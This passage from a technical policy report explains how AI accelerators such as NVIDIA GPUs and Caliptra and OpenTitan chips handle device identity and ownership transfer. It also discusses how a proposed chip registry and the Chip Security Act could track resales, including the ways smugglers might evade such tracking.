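An owner can use a spare slot to certify the device under its own authority. The Open Compute Project, which publishes open designs for data-center hardware, is drafting a specification for this with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom. The draft gives several reasons for an owner to issue its own certificate:

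- A data center with devices from many vendors can check them all against one root key.
- If an attacker later compromises a vendor's certificate authority, the owner can still trust the devices it has already certified.
- The owner can certify a key that depends on particular firmware, so that the certificate stops working if the firmware changes.

Several parts of the draft still say only "TODO", including the one on confidential computing.

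By default, Caliptra gives certificate slot 0 to the chip vendor, slot 2 to the owner and slot 3 to a tenant (a customer who rents the device), according to CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots*. Slot 1 is unused. Nobody can change slot 0 after the vendor fills it. Other designs may use different numbers, so a requester can ask the device which slot belongs to whom.

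Among shipping NVIDIA products, the BlueField-3 has documented slots for customers' certificate chains, though it is a network processor often used alongside GPUs, not an accelerator in the usual sense. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that slot 0 holds the factory chain and that customers can add their own chains in other slots. For NVIDIA's GPUs, neither the white paper nor the analysis by Gu and colleagues describes a slot that an owner can fill. The GPUs may lack the feature, or NVIDIA may not have documented it.

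### Keys that depend on firmware

Many of these devices follow a scheme called DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine, which the Trusted Computing Group specifies. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique device secret (UDS). As the chip starts, each layer of code measures the next layer and combines that measurement with its own secret:

secret 1 = HMAC(UDS, H(layer 1))

secret 2 = HMAC(secret 1, H(layer 2))

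Each layer derives a key pair from its secret, certifies the next layer's public key, and hides its own secret before the next layer runs. Changing layer 1 changes secrets 1 and 2 and the keys that depend on them. A compromised upper layer can't calculate the secrets of the layers below it. The TPM's firmware-limited endorsement keys use the same idea.

The BlueField-3 is a shipping example. At each boot it generates two certificates and keeps them in volatile memory. The first contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the second contains a hash of the main firmware. The key for the second certificate signs the device's measurements. The H100 derives its AK in a similar way.

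DICE alone gives an owner no keys of her own, because it derives every key from inputs that come from the manufacturer or the firmware. Two successive owners who run the same firmware get the same keys.

### Caliptra's two identities

Caliptra adds an input that the owner controls. It began in the Open Compute Project as a design for data-center chips, including CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source hardware group, now hosts its code and documentation.

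The vendor stores an encrypted 512-bit seed for the UDS in the chip's fuses. Caliptra can generate the seed or the vendor can inject one, as with a TPM's endorsement seed. At each cold boot, Caliptra's hardware decrypts the seed, derives the device's first key and erases the decrypted secret.

| Key | Inputs | Who certifies it | What changes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial device identifier (IDevID) | UDS | Chip vendor | Nothing |
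| Local device identifier (LDevID) | UDS and field entropy | IDevID key | Programming more field entropy |
| First firmware key | LDevID's secret, first firmware, debug settings, owner's code key | LDevID key | A change to any of these |
| Runtime key | First firmware's secret, main firmware | First firmware key | Any change above, or new main firmware |

In Caliptra, field entropy is a set of fuses that the owner can fill with random data, which gives the device a new LDevID key after the next reset. In a TPM, "LDevID" means a key that the owner certifies, but in Caliptra the device's own IDevID key certifies the LDevID first, and the owner's authority can certify it too.

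Field entropy is mainly meant to protect a new device whose UDS someone stole before delivery. The thief could derive the IDevID key and impersonate the device. But if the owner programs field entropy when the device arrives, the thief can't calculate the new LDevID key. The owner records that key and then rejects any other LDevID, even one certified by the IDevID key.

During the first registration, the thief could use the stolen IDevID key to vouch for a false LDevID, so the owner needs other evidence that it is talking to the device in front of it, such as a direct connection. Field entropy also doesn't help if an attacker reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for instance while the device is away for repair.

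### How often the LDevID can change

CHIPS Alliance's main specification is inconsistent about how many times an owner can do this. One passage describes four fuse slots of 8 bytes and another describes two of 16 bytes, which total 32 bytes either way. (These slots are unrelated to SPDM's certificate slots.) CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, which covers the later version 2.1.1, lists four separate 8-byte areas, so current designs probably allow four changes.

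The owner can fill any number of the four slots at once. Filling one adds 64 bits of randomness, so a thief who knows the UDS would have to search up to 2^64 possibilities. Filling all four makes a search infeasible but leaves no slot for later.

A seller with a free field entropy slot could fill it just before the sale. The device could then never derive the seller's LDevID key again, because nobody can restore a burned fuse. This would be the closest thing to clearing the device's identity, but it would use up a slot the buyer might want. CHIPS Alliance intends field entropy for buyers of new parts and doesn't expect a second-hand buyer to find any slots left.

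If a Caliptra device can't generate a new LDevID key for its buyer, it still works but keeps the seller's key. Caliptra has no general service for revoking LDevID certificates. CHIPS Alliance advises owners to keep a list of the LDevID certificates they accept, or else to revoke an authority further up the chain. A seller that keeps such a list can remove the device from it.

### Installing an owner's certificate

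To put its own certificate in a Caliptra device, an owner goes through these steps:

1. It checks the device against the vendor's chain in slot 0.
2. It sends a random number and asks for a certificate request for one of the device's keys, usually the LDevID.
3. The device returns the request inside a wrapper that contains the random number, signed with the runtime key.
4. The owner's authority checks the wrapper and issues a certificate.
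5. The owner sends the certificate to slot 2 with proof that it is authorized to do so.

The wrapper is needed because SPDM's ordinary certificate request is signed only by the key being certified, and that signature doesn't show that the key is in that device.

Without the check in step 5, malware could install false certificates or wear out the memory by writing to it repeatedly. Caliptra's design assumes the owner has already set up a credential and sent a TAKE_OWNERSHIP command. The CHIPS Alliance guide explains how to fill the owner's slot but not how to empty it for a sale.

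A certificate for a firmware-dependent key can become usable again after it stops matching the key. Suppose the seller certified the first firmware key. When the buyer installs her own code key, that firmware key changes and the seller's certificate no longer matches it. The Open Compute Project warns that such a certificate is only deactivated and works again if the old inputs return. The buyer could presumably reload a saved copy of the seller's firmware with the seller's public code key, and the device would again attest as the seller's. The seller should revoke the certificate rather than rely on the change of owner to disable it.

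### Device ownership transfer

Caliptra also has a feature called device ownership transfer, which controls what firmware a device will run. Hillier and Zhang, both of NVIDIA, wrote the Open Compute Project's specification for it. The owner installs a public code key, and the device then accepts only firmware with a matching signature, in addition to any signature that the vendor requires. The owner has three options:

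- With volatile ownership, the device forgets the code key when it loses power, and the owner installs it again at each start.
- With locked ownership, the code key stays. The owner also installs a lock key, and nobody can change the code key without a signature from it.
- The owner can install only the lock key. The device then uses the vendor's keys to check firmware, but nobody else can claim it.

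CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* explains how Caliptra locks ownership without needing secure storage. The device saves the two keys in ordinary flash memory and protects the record with an HMAC:

record key = KDF(device's root key, fuse count)

tag = HMAC(record key, code key ‖ lock key ‖ other data)

The fuse count starts at 0 and goes up by one each time an owner locks or unlocks the device, so an odd number means locked. The seller's lock raises the count to 1, the seller's unlock raises it to 2, and the buyer's lock raises it to 3. Someone who saved the seller's old record can't use it because the device now calculates a different record key. Replacing a TPM's hierarchy proof makes old key bundles useless for much the same reason.

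To sell a locked device, the company requests a challenge, signs it with its private lock key and sends back the signed challenge. The device burns a fuse at the next boot and erases the record. The code key stays in working memory until the device loses power, so the company also has to switch the device off. After that, the device is ready for the buyer's keys.

The old and new owners don't need to cooperate directly, because the device returns to a neutral state in between. But whoever reaches it first can claim it, as with a cleared TPM whose passwords are empty. Someone who intercepts the device in transit could lock it with their own keys.

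If the seller has lost its lock key, the device's vendor can override the lock during a repair. The specification lets vendors offer owners a way to turn off this override, which protects against a dishonest vendor but could leave a device that nobody can unlock. CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* treats the vendor's recovery key as optional, so some devices may not have an override.

Each cycle of locking and unlocking uses two fuse bits. The guide recommends at least 64 bits, enough for 32 cycles, and its reference design has 256 bits, enough for 128. When the bits run out, the device can no longer lock ownership and supports only volatile ownership. Few devices will have that many owners, so field entropy is likely to run out much sooner.

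Unlocking doesn't change the IDevID or the LDevID. Before a sale, a Caliptra owner therefore has to deal with the code and lock keys, the certificate in slot 2 and its credential, and the LDevID. The documents describe no single command that covers all of them.

Programming field entropy can also invalidate the saved ownership record, because some designs calculate the device's root key from the LDevID's secret. CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* warns that this can leave the device unusable or in need of recovery. To avoid this, the firmware has to protect a copy of the record with a key based on the IDevID, burn the fuses, and then seal the record again with the new key.

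### OpenTitan's creator and owner

OpenTitan gives the chip separate identities for its manufacturer, called the silicon creator, and its current silicon owner. According to OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, the creator gives the chip a Creator Identity and a certificate for it at the factory. The owner's secrets and an Owner Identity come later, either at the factory or when the chip changes hands.

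A potential owner first uses the Creator Identity to check that the chip is genuine. The Owner Identity that follows is unique to that chip and owner, according to Open Se Cura, a Google project that hosts a copy of the design documents. This identity is expected to stay the same until the owner changes, according to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, and each transfer creates a new one, according to an older version of OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*. OpenTitan thus separates the permanent identity from the owner's identity more completely than a Caliptra device with no field entropy left.

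The current transfer procedure, which OpenTitan marks as a draft, uses separate keys for different jobs. The owner key signs the chip's configuration and should stay offline. An unlock key starts a transfer, an activate key finishes it, and application keys sign firmware. To sell a chip to one particular buyer, the two parties do the following:

1. The seller signs an unlock command that contains the buyer's public key and a random number from the chip, so that nobody can reuse the command later. The chip restarts and will now accept only that buyer.
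2. The seller delivers the chip.
3. The buyer loads a configuration signed with her owner key.
4. She loads firmware signed with her application key, and the chip tries to start it.
5. If the firmware starts, she signs an activation command and the chip locks itself to her. If it doesn't, the chip can start the old firmware and she can try again.

The seller can also leave the buyer's key out of step 1, in which case the chip accepts any new owner. Including the key is safer because someone who intercepts the chip can't claim it. FIDO Device Onboard's vouchers give similar protection.

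OpenTitan's designers wanted transfers to work without the manufacturer's help or interference, but starting one requires the current owner's unlock key. If a seller disappears without unlocking the chip, the buyer can't unlock it. Some settings also prevent the unlock key from being used to change the owner, in case the key leaks. A seller who chose one of these settings would presumably have to change it before the sale.

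### Which designs are in use

NVIDIA's GPUs and the BlueField-3 are on the market. Caliptra's specification lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips as committed adopters, but it doesn't name any particular accelerator, so it doesn't show whether Google's TPUs or AMD's data-center GPUs have Caliptra, or which optional features they would support.

| Design | Permanent identity | Owner-specific key | Owner's clear command | Certificate authority | Status |
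| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Fused device identity key | Undocumented | Undocumented, a reset removes only session keys and data | NVIDIA | Shipping |
| NVIDIA BlueField-3 | Factory identity, with its chain in slot 0 | Customers can add certificate chains, but how they relate to keys is undocumented | Undocumented | NVIDIA, and the customer for its own chains | Shipping |
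| Caliptra 2.x | IDevID | LDevID, if the owner programmed field entropy | Unlocking removes the code and lock keys, but no command covers everything | Chip vendor, and optionally the owner | Specified, with committed adopters |
| OpenTitan | Creator Identity | Owner Identity | Unlocking, followed by the next owner's activation | Silicon creator and silicon owner | Specified, transfer procedure in draft |
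| Google TPUs and AMD data-center GPUs | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Caliptra's list of adopters names no specific accelerator |

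## Which parts of the TPM design carry over to accelerators?

Several proposals would create a registry of who holds each advanced accelerator, so a company selling a used AI server might one day have to tell a government who is buying it. The United States already restricts where such chips can go. A registry would need each chip to have an identity that lasts through every sale, and someone would have to check that identity each time. The TPM's designers provided a lasting identity but tried to keep most people from seeing it.

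### What a registry would record

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) traces mandatory chip reporting to a 2023 proposal by Fist and Grunewald, under which companies would report when they acquire, transfer or decommission a chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would require chip producers, sellers and resellers to report transfers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would instead make owners and data center operators responsible for reporting, and every sale would require an update with the new owner and location. The 2025 paper estimates that a regulator could set this up in less than a year.

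*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also keep each chip's ownership history and declared use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds a requirement to verify that chips declared broken or obsolete are out of service, so that nobody can quietly resell them.

Most of these proposals start from serial numbers, which are easy to fake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men illegally sent servers to China and set up non-working replicas in their place, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number, then confirming the result with a cryptographic attestation from a powered-on chip.

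Some governments also want to know where a chip is. In delay-based location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip answers using its own key, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 150 km away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. They therefore can't detect most local sales. If a company sells its server to the firm next door, the GPUs still pass the check, and only a report from the buyer or seller would reveal the sale.

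### The US position in December 2026

The United States has no general registry of accelerators, but its export rules still apply when a chip is resold. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a foreign company that resells a controlled chip is liable under those rules. NVIDIA isn't responsible for what happens after a distributor resells its chips, unless NVIDIA knew that the reseller meant to divert them.

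The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department power to keep a record of exported chips and their current users. The original bill is the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), and Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered a later version for the annual defence bill in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
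| --- | --- | --- |
| Required mechanism | Location verification | Location pings, on-site audits, a reliable company's statement that it can account for the chips, or another method |
| Record of location and current user | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one |
| Who must supply information for it | Holders of export licences | Also designers, makers, sellers, distributors and others |
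| If the chip reaches another user | Licence holder must report credible information | Commerce may require a report when a mechanism can't rule out illegal diversion |
| Deadline for the mechanism | 180 days | One year |

Both versions cover transfers within a foreign country, which under US export law include a change of user. The House version excludes chips inside the United States, so it wouldn't cover a sale there between two American companies. It also doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch or changes to a chip's hardware.

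The act wasn't law in early December. Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill, giving the sponsors the last approval they needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The final text may differ from both versions in the table.

Two other changes could affect a used server. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that new Commerce Department rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. NVIDIA also announced on 30 November that it will require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of GPUs. The software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, but NVIDIA did not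 say when the requirement will start.

### Five elements of the TPM design

The table gives a verdict on each element, assuming that a registry exists and that it wants to recognise a chip after every sale.

| TPM element | Verdict | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory-certified permanent key | Carries over unchanged | None |
| Owner keys that a clear destroys | Needs altering | The accelerator needs a replaceable secret for each owner |
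| Separate authority over identity and use | Needs altering | The owner can't turn off or replace the identity |
| Attestation CA | Needs altering | The accelerator needs new attestation keys for different customers |
| Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) | Fails as the registry's main tool | It could still hide chips from customers |

NVIDIA's fused device key already serves as the permanent key. A registry should store the public key next to the serial number, because the key is harder to move to another GPU than a sticker is.

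Avellar and Grunewald suggest that manufacturers give each chip a secret key for location checks and store it in a TPM or something similar. The TPM on the server's motherboard would be a poor place for this key. If the key were in the storage hierarchy, the seller would destroy it by clearing the TPM, and the buyer's GPUs could no longer respond to location checks. Moving a GPU to another server would also separate it from its key.

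**Owner keys.** The buyer of an H100 apparently gets the seller's attestation key (AK) if she runs the same firmware. A designer could fix this by adding an owner seed to the calculation:

AK = Derive(fused secret, firmware measurements, owner seed)

Clearing the accelerator would replace the owner seed with a new random value, much as a TPM replaces its storage seed. Storing the seed in fuses is difficult because each new seed would use up some of a limited supply. Caliptra's field entropy, for example, runs out after about four changes. The accelerator could instead keep an encrypted seed in ordinary flash memory, if the encryption key changes at each clear so that nobody can restore an old copy.

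A clear would also matter less for a GPU than for a TPM, because the GPU wipes its protected memory when it resets and the keys to the server's disks are usually stored elsewhere. The clear would mainly prevent two owners from sharing an AK.

In a TPM, the privacy administrator can turn off the endorsement hierarchy, and the platform firmware can replace the endorsement seed. A registry couldn't rely on a chip whose holder could do either. But the holder has a legitimate reason to decide who else can identify the chip. The accelerator could be designed to answer only identity requests signed by the registry or the owner. This would give considerable power to whoever controls the registry's public key in the firmware, which would normally be the manufacturer.

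Cloud computing also adds a party that the TPM's three roles don't cover. A customer who rents a GPU needs to verify it and protect her data, but she shouldn't be able to clear the owner's keys or change the owner.

The attestation CA's job is easier with an NVIDIA GPU than with a TPM because the GPU's device key already signs a certificate for its AK. The CA checks that certificate and issues another one that leaves out the chip's identity.

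Today the GPU sends its device certificate to every verifier, which gives away more than it seems to. Suppose a competitor rents 200 GPUs from a cloud company in March and 200 in April, and recognises ten of them from the month before. If the company assigns GPUs at random, the competitor can estimate the size of the fleet:

200 × 200 ÷ 10 = 4,000 GPUs

If an attestation CA issued the certificates, the competitor wouldn't see the device keys. The GPU would also have to use a different AK for each customer or session, because otherwise the AK would identify the GPU just like a serial number.

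Ordinary direct anonymous attestation (DAA) hides which chip produced an attestation, but the registry exists to identify the chip. DAA would suit the cloud company's customers better, since they only need to know they have rented a genuine GPU. As far as their published descriptions show, NVIDIA's GPUs, Caliptra and OpenTitan do not support it.

### Continuity for the registry, privacy from everyone else

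The TPM's designers wanted to prevent outsiders from linking a machine's successive owners, whereas an accelerator registry has to link them. These aims conflict only if the registry and outsiders receive the same evidence, so a designer could have each accelerator show a stable identity to the registry and temporary ones to everyone else.

An attestation CA that works with the registry could do this as follows:

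1. The seller reports the sale, and the buyer confirms it.
2. The registry sends each GPU a challenge, verifies the reply with the device key on file and changes the owner's name.
3. The GPU creates a new AK for the buyer, and the device key vouches for it.
4. The CA issues a certificate for the AK that gives the GPU's model but no serial number, and that expires after, say, thirty days.
5. The CA stops renewing the seller's certificates.

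The buyer's customers can't connect her GPUs to the seller. However, the registry has a complete list of who owns what, which a thief, a court or a hostile government might want. If the registry and a customer share records, they can identify which GPU the customer rented.

A fixed DAA basename would reveal less. The registry would always use the same basename and see the same pseudonym from a chip after every sale, while customers would use other basenames.

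| | Attestation CA | Fixed DAA basename |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the registry sees | The chip's factory identity | One pseudonym per chip |
| What a customer sees | A temporary AK | A different pseudonym |
| If they share records | They can identify the rented chip | They can't match the pseudonyms |
| If a chip goes missing | The registry has its serial number | The registry has only a pseudonym |

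For this to work, the DAA secret has to survive the sale, whereas a laptop's buyer wants it erased. If the pseudonyms used with customers came from the same secret, the buyer could have the chip recreate the seller's. The accelerator would need one permanent secret used only with the registry's basename, and another that each clear replaces. Neither secret could depend on a random share stored on the server, unless the seller handed over the registry's share. The issuer would also have to grant only one registry credential per chip, or an owner could make one chip look like two.

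The attestation CA seems a better choice than DAA for a national registry. The registry already records the owner's name, which is more sensitive than the serial number that DAA would hide. If a chip disappears, customs officers also need a number they can look for on the hardware, and NVIDIA needs to know which certificate to revoke.

DAA could be more useful in an international agreement, where one country lets another count its chips but won't reveal its purchasing records. The inspectors could use a new basename for each round of inspections. If somebody moved a chip to another data center to have it counted twice, its pseudonym would appear twice in that round. The next round's pseudonyms would be different, so the inspectors couldn't follow individual chips from one round to the next.

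### When the owner is the opponent

A laptop's owner usually wants its TPM to work, whereas the owner of a smuggled GPU wants its identification to fail and can work on the GPU in a workshop for as long as he likes.

Some of his methods don't require breaking any cryptography. He can leave the GPU switched off or disconnected, and a GPU that doesn't respond looks the same whether it is broken, in a warehouse or on its way to another country. Avellar and Grunewald note that location checks work only after somebody has installed a chip and connected it to a network, so they can't detect diversion during shipping.

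He can also report the GPU as dead. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, which had to replace about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, a company with 100,000 GPUs would replace about 450 a year, and it could report another fifty smuggled GPUs as dead without attracting much attention. The registry should therefore keep a dead chip's entry open until the manufacturer has received it or an inspector has watched its destruction.

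Extracting the device key is harder but more useful to an attacker. A small computer near the landmark server, holding a copy of the key, would answer every location check on time while the real GPU ran in another country. The voltage attack on AMD's firmware TPMs may not work on a GPU, but a server's GPUs are worth far more than a laptop, so the attacker could spend more on the attempt.

An owner can distort delay measurements by slowing the GPU's replies, which makes its position vaguer, or by using unusually fast private links, which make it seem closer than it is if the estimate assumes ordinary internet speeds. The speed of light still limits how far away the GPU can be for a given delay, as long as nobody has copied the key or taken over the landmark server.

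Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. The US export agency would pick a serial number from its registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby embassy or trade office. This is difficult to fake with a copied key, because the staff would have the chip itself and could check both its label and its attestation. But an honest owner would have to hand her chip to someone else, as she would for a repair. She should be able to clear it before shipping and enrol it again when it returns.

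### Who may clear an accelerator?

Anyone who can open a laptop's firmware menu can usually clear its TPM. Making a controlled GPU as easy to clear wouldn't let a smuggler change its registered identity, because its device key and registry entry would remain.

It therefore makes sense to treat clearing a chip and transferring it as separate acts. Clearing removes an owner's secrets and should be easy. The owner should be able to authorize it remotely, and someone at the machine should be able to do it without the owner's password, so that a buyer can still clear the chip if the seller disappears. A thief could also clear the chip, but he would get no more from it than from a cleared TPM. Transferring the chip changes the name in the registry and should require a signature from the registered owner, or evidence such as a receipt or a court order.

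A government might instead want the registry to approve every clear. This would prevent an owner from erasing her keys in an emergency, such as having to abandon a site, and an outage at the registry would stop all sales. It would also do little against smuggling. If the chip couldn't run until the registry approved its new owner, the approval would amount to a kill switch, which the House version of the Chip Security Act doesn't direct Commerce to require.

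The manufacturer's repair staff need a way to clear a GPU that a customer returns locked. They shouldn't need the owner's keys for this, and the owner should be able to see afterward that they did it.

A TPM leaves no signed proof of a clear that the seller or buyer could show to a stranger. An accelerator could do better with a receipt:

receipt = Sign(device key, "cleared" ‖ clear count ‖ random number from the verifier)

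The permanent key has to sign the receipt, since the clear would destroy any key that belonged to the owner. The clear count should only go up. If the registry has a receipt for clear 3 and the next one is for clear 5, somebody cleared the chip in between without reporting it. The chip should advance the count before it erases anything and produce the receipt on request, so that a power cut can't leave an unrecorded clear.

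Like a car's odometer reading, a high count could make a buyer suspicious, even if one careful owner had cleared the GPU twenty times. An unusually high count could also help outsiders recognise the chip, so only the owner, the prospective buyer and the registry should be able to request a receipt. The receipt would show that the chip erased its owner seed, but the seller may still have copies of data or keys that were never in the chip.

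### An eight-GPU server changes hands

Suppose the company sells its server, with eight NVIDIA GPUs, to a buyer in the same foreign country. Suppose also that the GPUs have no owner seed, as NVIDIA's published descriptions suggest. The company clears the server's TPM and reports the sale to a registry that stores each GPU's public device key. GPU 8 fails on arrival. The buyer enrols the other seven and returns GPU 8 to the manufacturer, which replaces it with GPU 9 under warranty.

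| Item | Before the sale | After the sale and repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server TPM's endorsement key and certificate | From the factory | Same |
| Server TPM's storage seed and the keys beneath it | Seller's | New seed, seller's keys unusable |
| Server TPM's AK and certificate | Seller's | Buyer's, and the seller has the old certificate revoked |
| Server's platform certificate | Matches the server | Out of date if it lists the GPUs |
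| Device keys and certificates of GPUs 1–7 | From the factory | Same |
| AKs of GPUs 1–7 | Derived from fuses and firmware | Same, if the buyer runs the same firmware |
| Session keys of GPUs 1–7 | Belong to the seller's sessions | Gone after a reset |
| Device key and AK of GPU 8 | In the server | In the faulty GPU, with the device certificate still valid |
| Device key and certificate of GPU 9 | In the manufacturer's stock | In the server |
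| Registry entries for GPUs 1–7 | Seller | Buyer, with the seller in the history |
| Registry entry for GPU 8 | Seller | Manufacturer, awaiting repair or destruction |
| Registry entry for GPU 9 | Manufacturer | Buyer |
| Seller's own list of permitted devices | TPM and GPUs 1–8 | None of them |
| Buyer's own list of permitted devices | None of them | TPM and GPUs 1–7 and 9 |

If the GPUs had an owner seed, the AKs of GPUs 1–7 would be different after the sale. The rest of the table could stay the same, with new entries added for the seeds and any clear receipts.

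The buyer has eight GPUs, as the seller said, but they aren't the same eight. Counting the chips wouldn't reveal this. Comparing their keys in a registry would show that the seller had transferred GPU 8 and the buyer had never confirmed it, but the record would look the same if someone had smuggled GPU 8 abroad. The manufacturer can resolve the question by confirming that it received GPU 8. If the GPU is too damaged to sign anything, the manufacturer's technicians have to rely on labels and physical inspection, and Super Micro's alleged replicas show why labels aren't enough.

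The registry should keep GPU 8's entry, because the manufacturer may repair the GPU and send it to another customer, whose registration should then continue the same record. If the manufacturer scraps the GPU, NVIDIA should revoke the certificate and the registry should close the entry.

Who does the repair could also matter legally. Under the House text, a US-headquartered company can satisfy the law by certifying that it keeps secure control of its chips, including their repair and disposal. The certification covers repairs only if the company or a subsidiary does or directly supervises them, so it would not cover a GPU swap that a local shop does on its own.

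### Supporters and critics

Supporters of chip-level tracking point to the scale of smuggling. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of controlled NVIDIA chips into China in three months of 2025. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smuggling happens. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would also help exporters, because officials who can detect diversion could approve more sales.

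A registry may be practical because so few factories make advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen as of 2023 and rates registries as feasible in the near term. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that delay-based checks would cost under $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. That is little for NVIDIA, but the estimate excludes costs to owners and the cost of staff to investigate alarms.

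The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's announcement about Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible in ordinary use, although it doesn't show that the tool can resist a determined owner.

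Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections give a company time to move chips, and that Commerce can choose inspections instead of location checks. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about timing is sound. A company that knows the date of an inspection can borrow GPUs for the day, and an inspector who checks only labels and quantities won't notice.

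Privacy is a weaker objection here than it was for laptops, because companies own most data-center accelerators. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests limiting tracking to particular chips or quantities for this reason. Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection, because a leaked registry would show competitors how much computing power a company had bought, when it expanded and perhaps when it ran short of money and started selling.

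Resale value could rise or fall. Extra checks delay a sale, and a buyer will pay less for a server she isn't sure she can enrol. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance. But a clean registry entry would show that a used GPU is genuine and not stolen, which a buyer can't easily learn today. Nobody seems to have published prices that would settle the question.

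The most serious objection may be the power that tracking would give the manufacturer. NVIDIA makes the GPUs, certifies their keys and can withdraw the certificates. With Fleet Intelligence, it will also check where many foreign customers' GPUs are. Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026), citing The Information, reports that NVIDIA already asks neoclouds for the names of their customers and can take chips back if a data center is late.

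If NVIDIA also ran the registry, it could delay or refuse the transfer of used GPUs that compete with its new ones. A public body with a published appeals procedure could run the registry instead. It could also issue its own certificate for each device key when it first registers the chip, so buyers could prove that a GPU is genuine even if NVIDIA stopped supporting that model or went out of business. They would still need NVIDIA for firmware and for the reference values used to check whether the firmware is unmodified.
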